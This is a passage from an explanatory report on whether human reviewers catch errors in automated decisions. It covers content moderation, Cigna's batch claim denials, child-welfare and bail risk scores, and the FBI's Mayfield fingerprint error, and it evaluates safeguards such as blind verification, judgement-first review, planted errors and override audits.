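Moderation can also harm the people who do it. They may spend their working day looking at violence and abuse, and Meta requires the firms that employ its reviewers to offer psychological support. TikTok says the number of shocking and graphic videos its moderators removed fell by 60 percent during 2024 because software dealt with more of them. A rule requiring a person to view every removed video would undo this benefit.

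These are strong arguments for letting software make the first decision, but much weaker ones for automating appeals, because appeals are far fewer and the user has often already lost the post. The need for speed does not rule out a later check either. If TikTok's EU moderators had only reviewed the 104 million removals, they would have had about 89 seconds for each. They have other work, and nobody needs to inspect every piece of spam, but a platform could remove a post at once and have a person check a random sample of removals afterwards, including those that nobody appealed.

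Meta already does something like this. Before launching a new automated tool, it records what the tool would have removed, and people assess those decisions. It also audits random samples of decisions made by software and human reviewers. These checks could find errors that appeals miss, particularly if the people checking do not know the first decision.

TikTok also expects language models to moderate some content more precisely and consistently than people. That may well be right, given how quickly the models have improved. Human review would then be most useful when reviewers can get information the software could not, as in Mark's case.

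### Cigna's batch denials

Cigna's doctors reviewed denials too quickly to be defensible, even by the standards of content moderation. Many US states require a health insurer to have one of its doctors review a claim before refusing it for medical reasons. Regulators expect that doctor to examine the patient's records and the coverage rules and use their expertise, according to Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, who investigated Cigna for the news organisation ProPublica.

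Cigna's PXDX system compared the billed test or procedure with the diagnosis and flagged claims where the two did not match the company's list. A doctor could then reject a batch of fifty claims in ten seconds without opening a patient file. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said, as quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. ProPublica found from company documents that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022.

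At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials add up to 100 hours of work. Spending five minutes on each file would take 25,000 hours, so Cigna would have needed about 78 full-time doctors for those two months. The average doesn't show how long any particular claim took, but a doctor who signs a denial without opening the file has reviewed it in name only, and can't know whether the patient had a good reason for the test or whether the diagnosis code was wrong.

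Cigna replied that PXDX was a simple tool for sorting inexpensive claims, did not use AI, and did not deny anyone care because it ran after treatment. A denial could not take away treatment the patient had already received, but it could leave the patient with the bill. Whether the tool used AI does not affect the quality of the review, because a doctor who never opens the file would miss a sophisticated model's errors as easily as those of a list of codes.

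An appeal could in principle correct these denials. When the chair of a congressional committee asked Cigna for documents, she noted that members of its Medicare Advantage plans, private plans within the public insurance programme for older people, appealed about one in five refusals to approve a procedure in advance. About 80 percent of those appeals succeeded, ProPublica reported. But most insured people rarely appeal. According to PBS, federal data show that customers appealed about 0.2 percent of more than 49 million denials in 2021. At that rate, patients would have appealed about 600 of the 300,000 PXDX denials. Even if 80 percent of those appeals succeeded, Cigna would have had to pay only about 480 of the claims.

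Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023, and in 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to continue. A California law in force since January 2025 bars software from denying care as medically unnecessary. A licensed doctor or other qualified professional must make that decision and consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances. Arizona passed a law in 2025 that requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

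These laws are better than simply requiring a doctor's signature because they specify what the doctor must look at. The insurer's computer can record whether the doctor opened the file and for how long, so a regulator could detect another PXDX without judging the medicine. It would be harder to detect a doctor who opens every file, waits a minute, and approves whatever the software recommended. To do that, the regulator would need to give doctors some claims that the software had wrongly marked for denial and count how many of those denials they approve.

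## When people overrule the machine, and whether it helps

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to a test of whether staff catch a machine's mistakes. Workers at the county's child-abuse hotline use a risk score, and the fault made some of the scores wrong without the workers knowing. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later compared the scores the workers had seen with the ones they should have seen. Their study is among the best evidence that staff can catch such mistakes in the course of ordinary work.

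### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

A hotline worker decides whether to *screen in* a call, that is, to send a social worker to investigate the family. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that uses public records, such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history, to predict whether a child will be the subject of another call or end up in care outside the home. The tool shows the worker the highest prediction for any child in the family, on a scale from 1 to 20. If the prediction for care outside the home is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

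The fault made some database queries return zero, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. Most of the resulting errors were small, but some wrongly added or removed the mandatory label. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined 11,802 calls in which the worker had seen a score and was free to decide.

The workers were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those that should have had a higher score and about 30 percent of the others. The investigations supported their judgement, as social workers offered services to more than half of the underestimated families they visited but to only 15 percent of the others in that range.

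The screeners were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They screened in 57 percent of the cases that wrongly carried the mandatory label, compared with 66 percent of all cases that carried it. They would have investigated some of the wrongly labeled families even without the label, since they screened in about 45 percent of calls overall.

The workers did take some account of the tool. After its introduction, they screened in 71 percent of the cases that warranted the mandatory label, up from 58 percent before, while the overall screen-in rate stayed the same.

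De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they had other information. They had heard the call, which the tool did not use, and they could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. The fault affected neither source. The workers had also learned to read these records before the tool existed, and the researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well. The tool did not show reasons for its score. A list of its inputs might have exposed the fault, but it might also have led workers to think they did not need to open the records.

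A "wrong" score in this study is one that the software miscalculated. A correctly calculated score can also misjudge a family, and a worker who reads the same records may then make the same mistake. There is some evidence that the workers could correct these errors too. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research that found that decisions based on the Allegheny score alone would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding the score.

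### Aversion and selective adherence

People also reject good advice from algorithms, which psychologists call *algorithm aversion* after experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). In those experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecast, even when they had evidence that the algorithm was more accurate. Later experiments found that people accept an algorithm more readily if they have some control over its output, and will give up some accuracy for that control. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported the opposite preference, for algorithmic over human judgement.

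The kind of task may explain some of the disagreement. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias has used tasks like diagnosis, where a right answer already exists, while most research on aversion has used forecasts. Even excellent forecasts of whether somebody will commit a crime are often wrong, so their users see many failures. The radiologists described earlier are an exception to this pattern, since they gave too little weight to an AI's diagnoses.

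Aversion makes reviewers follow the machine less often without making them better at spotting its errors. Someone who rejects a third of all outputs at random will correct a third of the machine's errors and spoil a third of its right answers.

People also accept advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants followed the prediction no more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. In a second experiment, they varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this *selective adherence*. They did not find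 it in a later experiment with Dutch civil servants, shortly after a scandal over discrimination in the childcare benefits system. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to the problem.

*'Just like I thought'* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Officers who behave this way will correct the software when it is wrong and their intuition is right, but they will miss any error they share with it.

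An average follow rate can hide differences between groups. Suppose reviewers accept 20 percent of a system's errors about the majority and 70 percent of its errors about a minority. If a fifth of the errors concern the minority, the overall follow rate is 30 percent, which looks respectable.

### How good an override has to be

Overriding the machine reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they introduce. For yes-or-no decisions, let e be the machine's error rate, f the follow rate, and o the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then

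total error = e × f + (1 − e) × o

The first term covers the machine's errors that the reviewer lets stand, and the second covers the errors that the reviewer adds. The total is lower than e, the error rate without any review, only if

o < e × (1 − f) ÷ (1 − e)

Suppose the machine errs in 5 percent of cases and the follow rate is 80 percent. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 10 of the 50 errors. To reduce the total number of errors, the reviewer must spoil fewer than 10 of the 950 correct outputs, so o must be below about 1.05 percent. The table gives the limit for other values.

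| Machine's error rate | Limit on o if f = 80% | Limit on o if f = 50% | Limit on o if f = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 5% | 1.05% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Written as a likelihood ratio, the condition is that the reviewer must be (1 − e) ÷ e times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, where e is the machine's error rate. That is 4 times if the machine errs in 20 percent of cases, 19 times at 5 percent and 99 times at 1 percent. A reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore go from helping to doing harm when the machine improves.

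Hua's volunteers compared faces with the help of a system that was right 92.3 percent of the time. They ended up disagreeing with about 26 percent of its errors and 17 percent of its correct verdicts. That is a ratio of roughly 1.5, and they needed 12 just to correct as many verdicts as they spoiled.

The formula counts every error equally, but errors often differ in how much harm they do. If wrongly refusing a benefit does ten times as much harm as wrongly paying one, a reviewer who checks only refusals can overturn many correct refusals and still do more good than harm. If 5 percent of the machine's refusals are wrong, the required ratio falls from 19 to 1.9. Review is therefore easier to justify when it covers only decisions that could seriously hurt someone.

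### Judges who depart from risk scores

American bail judges decide whether a defendant may go home before trial, and many of them see a score that predicts whether the person will miss court or be arrested again. When judges override the score, their decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. A judge may also override the score just because they are more lenient than its designers.

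Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around both problems. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city on the US east coast. The judges overrode 54 percent of recommendations to detain and 12 percent of recommendations to release, or 18 percent overall. For each judge, the researchers calculated

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

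The misconduct rate is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, the researchers compared them with the 80 percent who had the lowest risk scores, so leniency alone could not make the judge look better or worse. Some defendants in that low-risk group had been detained. Because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, the researchers could estimate how they would have behaved from the records of judges who released nearly everyone below a given score.

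On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent beat it. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Their results seem to differ because of how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, and the weaker judges to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and detained more low-risk people after hearing that an unrelated defendant on release had been arrested for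 a violent crime.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a more favourable picture of human judgement. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 hearings, randomised by whether the judge saw a risk assessment. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43 percent of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52 percent after seeing it. Overruling the tool was useful, because following it every time would have produced more errors, mainly by requiring cash from people who would have behaved well without it. But the judge's error rate was the same with or without the tool.

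The two studies measure different things. The Dane County trial counted unnecessary cash bail as an error, so the judge got credit for being more lenient than the tool. Angelova and colleagues deliberately removed that credit. Their method is better for testing whether judges can tell defendants apart, while the trial is closer to what defendants experience.

Overrides can also make decisions fairer or less fair. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a tool in Virginia that would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, but they often didn't. The same judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same score. In Kentucky, judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

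Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review such studies in *Man and Machine* and conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. They find no sign that judges rely on the scores too much, and in Virginia the tool's influence even declined over time. This is good evidence against the idea that people always defer to machines. Green describes how the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing because judges would use their discretion. The evidence gives less support to that reasoning, because judges often use their discretion without improving the result.

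### People and AI together, on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments from many fields. They measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. On average, people working with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the people alone or the AI alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

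An October 2026 update covers generative AI, which the first analysis had mostly left out. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone, which is a good reason to give people AI. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of people alone and AI alone. This result matters more to an organisation deciding whether to add a reviewer to a machine that already works well, and it suggests that the reviewer will often lower average performance.

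Several things weaken that conclusion. "The better of the two" is a demanding standard, because in a small experiment one side may have come out ahead by luck. Many of the tasks involved creating something, such as a text, which has little in common with checking a decision about a person. The average score can also fall even if reviewers prevent a few disastrous errors. Vaccaro and colleagues add that the AI agents may have misread some studies. They had a second AI from a different model family check samples of the agents' work, but acknowledge that both could make similar errors.

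The update also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation across studies, but it fits what happened in Allegheny County, where the tool summarised the records and the worker listened to the caller.

### Who takes the blame

Reviewers also have to consider what happens to them if an override goes wrong. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a change in Kentucky that affected this risk for bail judges. The judges could already learn from a court officer whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended release without a cash payment for everyone at low or moderate risk, but the calculation of risk stayed the same.

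Judges became 50 percent more likely to release such defendants without requiring cash. Some judges had not used the risk levels before, so part of the increase could come from new information. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, although judges learned nothing new about them from the risk level.

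Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point out that the law had recommended release. The judges may also have been trying to do what the legislature wanted, which would also fit the data. The effort of explaining an override probably mattered little, since a judge only had to say a few words, such as "flight risk", over the phone.

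People lose this protection from blame when they depart from a score. Albright describes calls to remove a Milwaukee district attorney after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Critics objected partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. A school therapist expressed the same worry about a tool that flags a patient as high risk, asking, "you're just going to let them go?"

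Blame also pushes people to override toward the decision they are less likely to be faulted for. If a released defendant commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but nobody can prove that a detained defendant would have behaved well. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, court officers could recommend departing from the algorithm if a supervisor agreed. They did so in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always in favour of detention.

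Allegheny County's approval rule is one-sided too. A worker needs a supervisor's permission to drop a case with the mandatory label, but not to investigate one with a low score. The county may reasonably consider a missed case of abuse worse than an unnecessary visit. But the rule makes false alarms harder to correct than missed cases, which may be one reason workers caught fewer false alarms.

Strict approval rules can also lead people to hide their overrides. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) describes a child-welfare agency that used a scoring system to set payment rates. Caseworkers who wanted a higher rate could ask for an exception, which needed a supervisor's approval, but frustrated caseworkers found it easier to manipulate the scores. As with the loan officers who re-entered figures until an applicant passed, the system's output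 then appeared in the records to match the person's judgment.

Supervisors who monitor override rates also need to know how many of the overrides were right, because reviewers with the same rate can have opposite effects on accuracy. Two reviewers might each handle 1,000 cases with the same 50 machine errors, and each override 50 outputs. The first corrects 40 errors and spoils 10 right answers, which reduces the total from 50 errors to 20. The second corrects 10 and spoils 40, which raises it to 80. A target for fewer overrides would discourage the first reviewer, and a target for more would encourage the second. The skilled and unskilled bail judges also had similar override rates.

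### Conditions for catching errors

Of the possible reasons that overruling the machine helps, access to separate information has the strongest evidence. The hotline workers had the call and the original records, and the best bail judges made good use of facts the algorithm did not include. But access to such facts is not enough. The weaker judges read the same kind of reports and did worse than the algorithm, partly because they focused on the wrong details.

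Time matters most when there is something to look up. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the hotline workers had time to inspect the records. The bail judges usually decided before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The better judges worked under the same conditions, so more time would probably have helped the others only if they had spent it on more useful information.

Feedback teaches reviewers which details are useful. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, members of the public predicted reoffending fairly well when they were told after each answer whether they were right. People in similar experiments without feedback did considerably worse. Real decisions rarely provide such complete feedback. A bail judge can learn that a released defendant was arrested again, but not that a detained one would have stayed out of trouble. A hotline can find out what happened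 to families it investigated. It can also check later records for families it did not investigate, but less reliably.

Reviewers also need enough authority to act on what they know. The hotline workers had it in practice, since about a third of the cases with the mandatory label did not lead to an investigation. No study here varied these four conditions separately, so their relative importance is uncertain, but authority seems to depend most on the other three. The bail judges could override the algorithm for any reason, and most of them made worse predictions when they did.

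## Procedures that keep the second judgement independent

A reviewer who has useful information of their own can still misread it after seeing the machine's answer. One of the FBI's best-known mistakes happened this way, and forensic laboratories have since developed procedures to prevent a repeat. Some of these procedures also work for people reviewing AI output.

### The Brandon Mayfield error

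In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators and sent images of it to the FBI. An FBI examiner marked seven features of the print and searched a database of prints from tens of millions of people. One of the candidates the search returned was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The examiner declared a match, and the head of the unit, a second examiner and a court-appointed expert all agreed. The FBI held Mayfield for two weeks, until Spanish police identified the print as Ouhnane Daoud's.

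The US Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, later found in its *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* that the two men's fingerprints were unusually similar. The examiner had charted 15 features that the print from the bag supposedly shared with Mayfield's, and ten of them also fitted Daoud's finger. The other five did not exist there. They were blurred areas that looked like features only to someone who had already seen Mayfield's print.

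The examiner had also changed the type or position of five of the seven features marked before the search, each time to fit Mayfield better. Four of those five had been right originally. The Inspector General called this circular reasoning, because the examiner used Mayfield's print to interpret the evidence and then used that interpretation as evidence against Mayfield.

The computer search increased the danger of a false identification, because it selects the prints most likely to confuse an examiner. A fingerprint expert who had spent 14 years on a board that investigated false identifications remembered 25 to 30 of them, and all but one involved a candidate from a computer search.

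### Recording the evidence before seeing the suspect

*Linear sequential unmasking* is a forensic procedure in which examiners study and document the evidence from the crime scene before they see anything from a suspect, so that the suspect's sample can't influence their first reading of the evidence. They receive other information only when they need it.

The FBI had adopted the core of this procedure by 2011, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). Examiners must mark up a photograph of the crime-scene print before they look at any known print. If they notice another feature during the comparison, they record it on a second photograph, so that a reviewer can see which features they found only after seeing the suspect's print.

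In the Mayfield case, such a record would have exposed the five changes and the five imaginary features, but the ten real similarities might still have convinced the examiner. The FBI said that it had issued no report with a known fingerprint error since 2004, but this is weak evidence that the procedure works, because false identifications can go undiscovered. The main drawback is the paperwork, which is required even for searches that lead nowhere.

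Police could do something similar with a face search. Before seeing any candidates, an examiner would list the scars, moles and ear shape visible in the probe image, and note which parts of the face were too blurred to use.

### Hiding the first examiner's conclusion

In 2004, the FBI had a second examiner verify every identification, but the verifier knew the first examiner's conclusion. The unit chief admitted that knowing his colleagues' conclusions had biased his review of the Mayfield match. In thousands of identifications since 2001, no disagreement between an examiner and a verifier had reached him, which means either that the first examiners were extremely careful or that the verifiers were catching very few errors.

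The Inspector General did not find enough evidence to blame the verification procedure for the error, partly because the court's expert had made the same mistake without any pressure to agree with FBI colleagues. But the expert also knew the FBI's conclusion, and later said that "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". The expert's mistake therefore doesn't show what an examiner who did not know the FBI's conclusion would have decided.

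In *blind verification*, the second examiner does not know what the first one concluded. The FBI introduced it for several kinds of cases, including those that depend on a single print. A supervisor chooses a verifier from another team and provides a photograph of the print, because an image from the search system would reveal that the computer had proposed a match. Verifiers also receive prints that the first examiner excluded or could not decide on, so they can't assume that the first examiner declared a match. Examiners told the Inspector General that they could not guess the first conclusion.

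The best evidence for independent second examinations comes from an FBI study in which many examiners independently compared the same prints. A second examiner would have caught every false identification and most of the wrongful exclusions. The FBI also blindly re-examined 174 earlier identifications from computer searches and confirmed them all, but that result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.7 percent. Two examiners can also independently make the same mistake when prints from different people look very similar.

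Blind verification requires a second full examination, so the FBI doesn't use it for everything. Its benefit can disappear when two examiners disagree and then discuss the case. The Inspector General worried that one examiner might be "talked into" agreeing and recommended giving disputed cases to new examiners. The FBI kept the discussions, but it now documents each dispute and has another examiner blindly verify any resulting identification.

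### Answering before the machine

*Judgement-first review* applies the same idea to AI. The reviewer records an answer before seeing the machine's output, so the output can't anchor that first answer. After seeing the output, the reviewer may revise the answer.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's results together with the image, and the other eight saw them only after recording their own diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71 percent of the time and the second group 65 percent.

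Those who answered first did better than the other group when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right. On the findings that experts were least likely to dispute, they were right in 66 percent of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 62 percent for the other group. Where the AI was right, they were right 94 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the other group. Overall accuracy was 90 percent for those who answered first, 91 percent for the other group and 94 percent for the AI alone. The groups were too small to establish differences of this size. Both groups took about the same time per image, which surprised the researchers.

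After seeing the AI's results, the judgement-first group changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5 percent of the answers that had contradicted the AI. They kept their independence but made little use of a system that was more accurate than they were. Judgement-first review therefore seems more useful for producing a second piece of evidence than for making the final decision more accurate.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer benefit from judging first when the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged defendants from witness statements. A fictitious AI assessed two cases correctly and the third incorrectly. People who judged the third case before seeing the AI's assessment were more accurate than those who saw it first.

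However, people who have given a right answer may still abandon it, as participants in the time-pressure experiment with face pairs did. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) had 94 radiographers and students look for injuries in X-rays before showing them the output of an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. The AI's feedback generally made them more accurate, but not when the AI was wrong.

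*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which a person's first answer to a visual puzzle differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer in 82 percent of cases when they had the least confidence in their own, and in 36 percent when they had the most. A beginner who lacks confidence may therefore gain little protection from answering first.

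Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's does not necessarily teach people to check claims better. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports a study in which 552 adults practised checking health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first, while others saw the evidence and committed to an answer before the AI's appeared. About eight days later, 474 of them returned and checked new claims without AI. Those who had answered first did no better than those who had seen the AI's answer first. The AI had always been right during practice, so neither group had learned what its mistakes looked like.

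### Keeping the first answer on record

An organisation should keep reviewers' first answers even if they change their minds, because the final decision alone doesn't show those changes. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording a clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and then examining changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right.

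Researchers also need a record of a person's first answer to measure deference. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first answer to match the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if the first answer already agreed with the AI's, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or had the same opinion.

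The record also helps a judge or supervisor see how much the reviewer's opinion adds. An examiner who says "match" before seeing the computer's verdict has provided a second piece of evidence, though both may still be wrong because of shared data or a lookalike. An examiner who first says "unsure" and changes to "match" after seeing the verdict has added much less. In the Mayfield case, investigators needed the features marked for the search, which were still on file, to show how the examiner's reading had changed.

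Reviewers in a hurry may enter any answer just to see the machine's. An organisation can detect this by comparing the accuracy of first answers with what the same people achieve when they work entirely without the machine.

### Two separate judgements and a tie-breaker

A reviewer can't defer to an AI answer they never see. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

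The researchers simulated this procedure by combining the AI's answers with answers people had given without its help. They used ten datasets from earlier studies, on subjects including skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest predictions. On average, the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. It needed a tie-breaker in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task.

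| When the AI contradicted the first person | AI as adviser | Separate tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right: final answer followed it | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong: final answer rejected it | 80% | 47% |

The procedure was more accurate mainly because people who saw the AI's advice too often rejected it when it was right. Tie-breakers had no earlier answer to defend. But when the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than showing people the AI's advice. This is a serious drawback for a corroboration rule, which is meant to catch the AI's errors.

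A safer version would treat disagreement as a reason to look for new evidence before doing anything that could harm someone. In the earlier example, the machine errs in 5 percent of cases and the reviewer, whose errors are unrelated to the machine's, errs in 10 percent, so they would disagree in 14 percent. The organisation would have to investigate those cases further, as the Dutch breast-screening programme did when its two readers disagreed. The machine and the reviewer would both be wrong in only 0.5 percent of all cases.

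In Berger and colleagues' data, a weak tie-breaker generally made the procedure less accurate than AI advice, while a strong one produced large gains. Since most cases don't need a tie-breaker, an organisation can reserve its most experienced staff for that role.

### Evidence that does not depend on the match

None of these procedures helps when the machine has selected a lookalike and a witness identifies that person in good faith. Detroit addresses this with a rule that a face match plus a photo lineup is not enough for an arrest warrant. Such a rule will also delay some cases against guilty people, and nobody seems to have measured how many.

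Read literally, a rule that accepts only evidence obtained without the match would exclude good evidence, such as phone records that police requested only because the match gave them a name. It would also accept a witness's earlier description of a thin face and a moustache, which might fit a lookalike just as well. Lawmakers should instead require evidence that would probably look different if the match were wrong, and list in the rule common kinds of evidence that fail this test.

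The Mayfield investigation shows why investigators should apply that test to everything they find after a match. Agents learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. Both facts were true, but they were very weak evidence of whose finger had touched the bag. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that these facts had probably made the laboratory less willing to reconsider the match after Spanish police questioned it. The unit chief conceded that examiners might have caught the error if the suspect had been somebody like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising.

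### Forced reflection, explanations and confidence scores

Some designs show reviewers the AI's answer but try to make them think before accepting it. A program can withhold the answer until the reviewer asks for it, or delay displaying it. Fogliato and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which such measures reduced reliance on AI and improved performance but took more time. In one experiment Agudo and colleagues describe, participants tried to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. They deferred less to the AI's mistakes when they answered before it did, but they still sometimes deferred.

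Explanations are less dependable. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. But in the dermatology trial described earlier, most doctors who thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer abandoned their own correct one. In Berger and colleagues' data on skin cancer, dermatologists were no more accurate with explanations than with the AI's advice alone.

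An explanation helps reviewers catch errors only if it looks less convincing when the answer is wrong. If it looks equally good either way, it may just make people more willing to agree. For example, a heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the result, can point to a plausible area even when the diagnosis is wrong. Developers can test for this by showing reviewers explanations for right and wrong answers and counting how often they find each kind convincing.

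Another study cited in *First Impressions* found that confidence scores can help people judge when to trust a model. But the way a program displays the scores matters. In Fogliato and colleagues' test, a red triangle appeared beside every finding that the AI scored at 60 percent confidence or higher. Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 20 percent of the findings that scored just below this threshold and 48 percent of those just above it.

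The radiologists who answered first reported 25 and 40 percent. They rarely changed their answers, so most of their 15-point gap probably came from real differences between the X-rays. The other group's gap was 28 points, and the extra 13 probably came from seeing the triangle. A program that shows the score without a warning symbol would avoid this sudden jump.

### Planting errors

Airport security tests its baggage screeners with software that inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into an X-ray of an ordinary bag. After the screener responds, the software reveals the false image. A benefits office or hospital could similarly give its reviewers old cases with known outcomes and attach wrong recommendations to them. These planted cases, often called seeded errors, measure the follow rate directly. They can reveal that a reviewer depends on the machine, but they don't correct that dependence.

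Planted errors may also keep people alert. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites research in which experts became less vigilant when automation was reliably right and recovered when its reliability varied. An organisation has to keep planting errors to get this benefit. A week-long burst of tests would make errors unusually common and could overstate how many staff normally catch.

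Realistic errors can take a lot of work to make. After the Mayfield case, an internal FBI team proposed that up to a tenth of blind-verification packages contain difficult prints that did not match. Examiners tried to prepare some and found it slow and difficult, so the laboratory dropped the idea. An organisation also needs a fair number of planted errors to estimate how often reviewers let them stand. If reviewers let 20 out of 100 stand, the true rate is probably between 13 and 29 percent.

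Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the machine's own. Ghanem proposes a ratio that would reveal this:

share of the machine's own errors missed ÷ share of planted errors missed

If reviewers miss 20 percent of the errors a colleague planted but 60 percent of the AI's own errors, they miss the AI's errors three times as often. This suggests that the reviewers share the AI's weaknesses or defer to it when it is wrong. Equal miss rates would indicate independence, provided that the planted errors are a fair comparison.

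### Comparing overrides with known errors

An auditor can sometimes detect poor review without opening a single file. Suppose a benefits office reviews 1,000 automated decisions from a system with a known error rate of 5 percent, and its staff override five. The system made about 50 errors. Even if all five overrides were right, at least 45 errors stood, so the follow rate is at least about 90 percent. In general,

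minimum follow rate = 1 − (number of overrides ÷ number of machine errors)

Chance variation in the number of errors hardly affects the conclusion. With 37 errors, at least 86 percent would have gone uncorrected, and with 64, at least 92 percent. The error rate matters much more. If it were 0.5 percent, five overrides could have corrected every error. The auditor therefore needs an error rate measured on the office's own cases by people who did not rely on the system, not the seller's laboratory figure.

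This test can expose bad review, but passing it doesn't prove that the review is good, because the number of overrides doesn't show how many were right. To judge that, the auditor would have to examine the overridden cases and a random sample of those the staff accepted.

The method works best for decisions with a clear right answer, such as whether someone's income exceeds a limit. Officials in Catalonia depart from RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, only 3.2 percent of the time, according to Agudo and colleagues. Of the prisoners it rates as high risk, only 18 percent reoffend. An auditor can't simply count the other 82 percent as errors, because a prisoner can be a high risk and still not reoffend, so these figures alone don't show that officials defer too much.

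### One investigation or thousands of decisions

In a single criminal investigation, nobody yet knows the right answer, and a judge can learn nothing about this suspect from the fact that there were five overrides in 1,000 cases. An innocent person may be in jail before an audit finds the problem. Sequential unmasking, blind verification and strict rules on evidence suit these cases because they apply before anyone acts. They take hours of skilled work, which is reasonable for an arrest.

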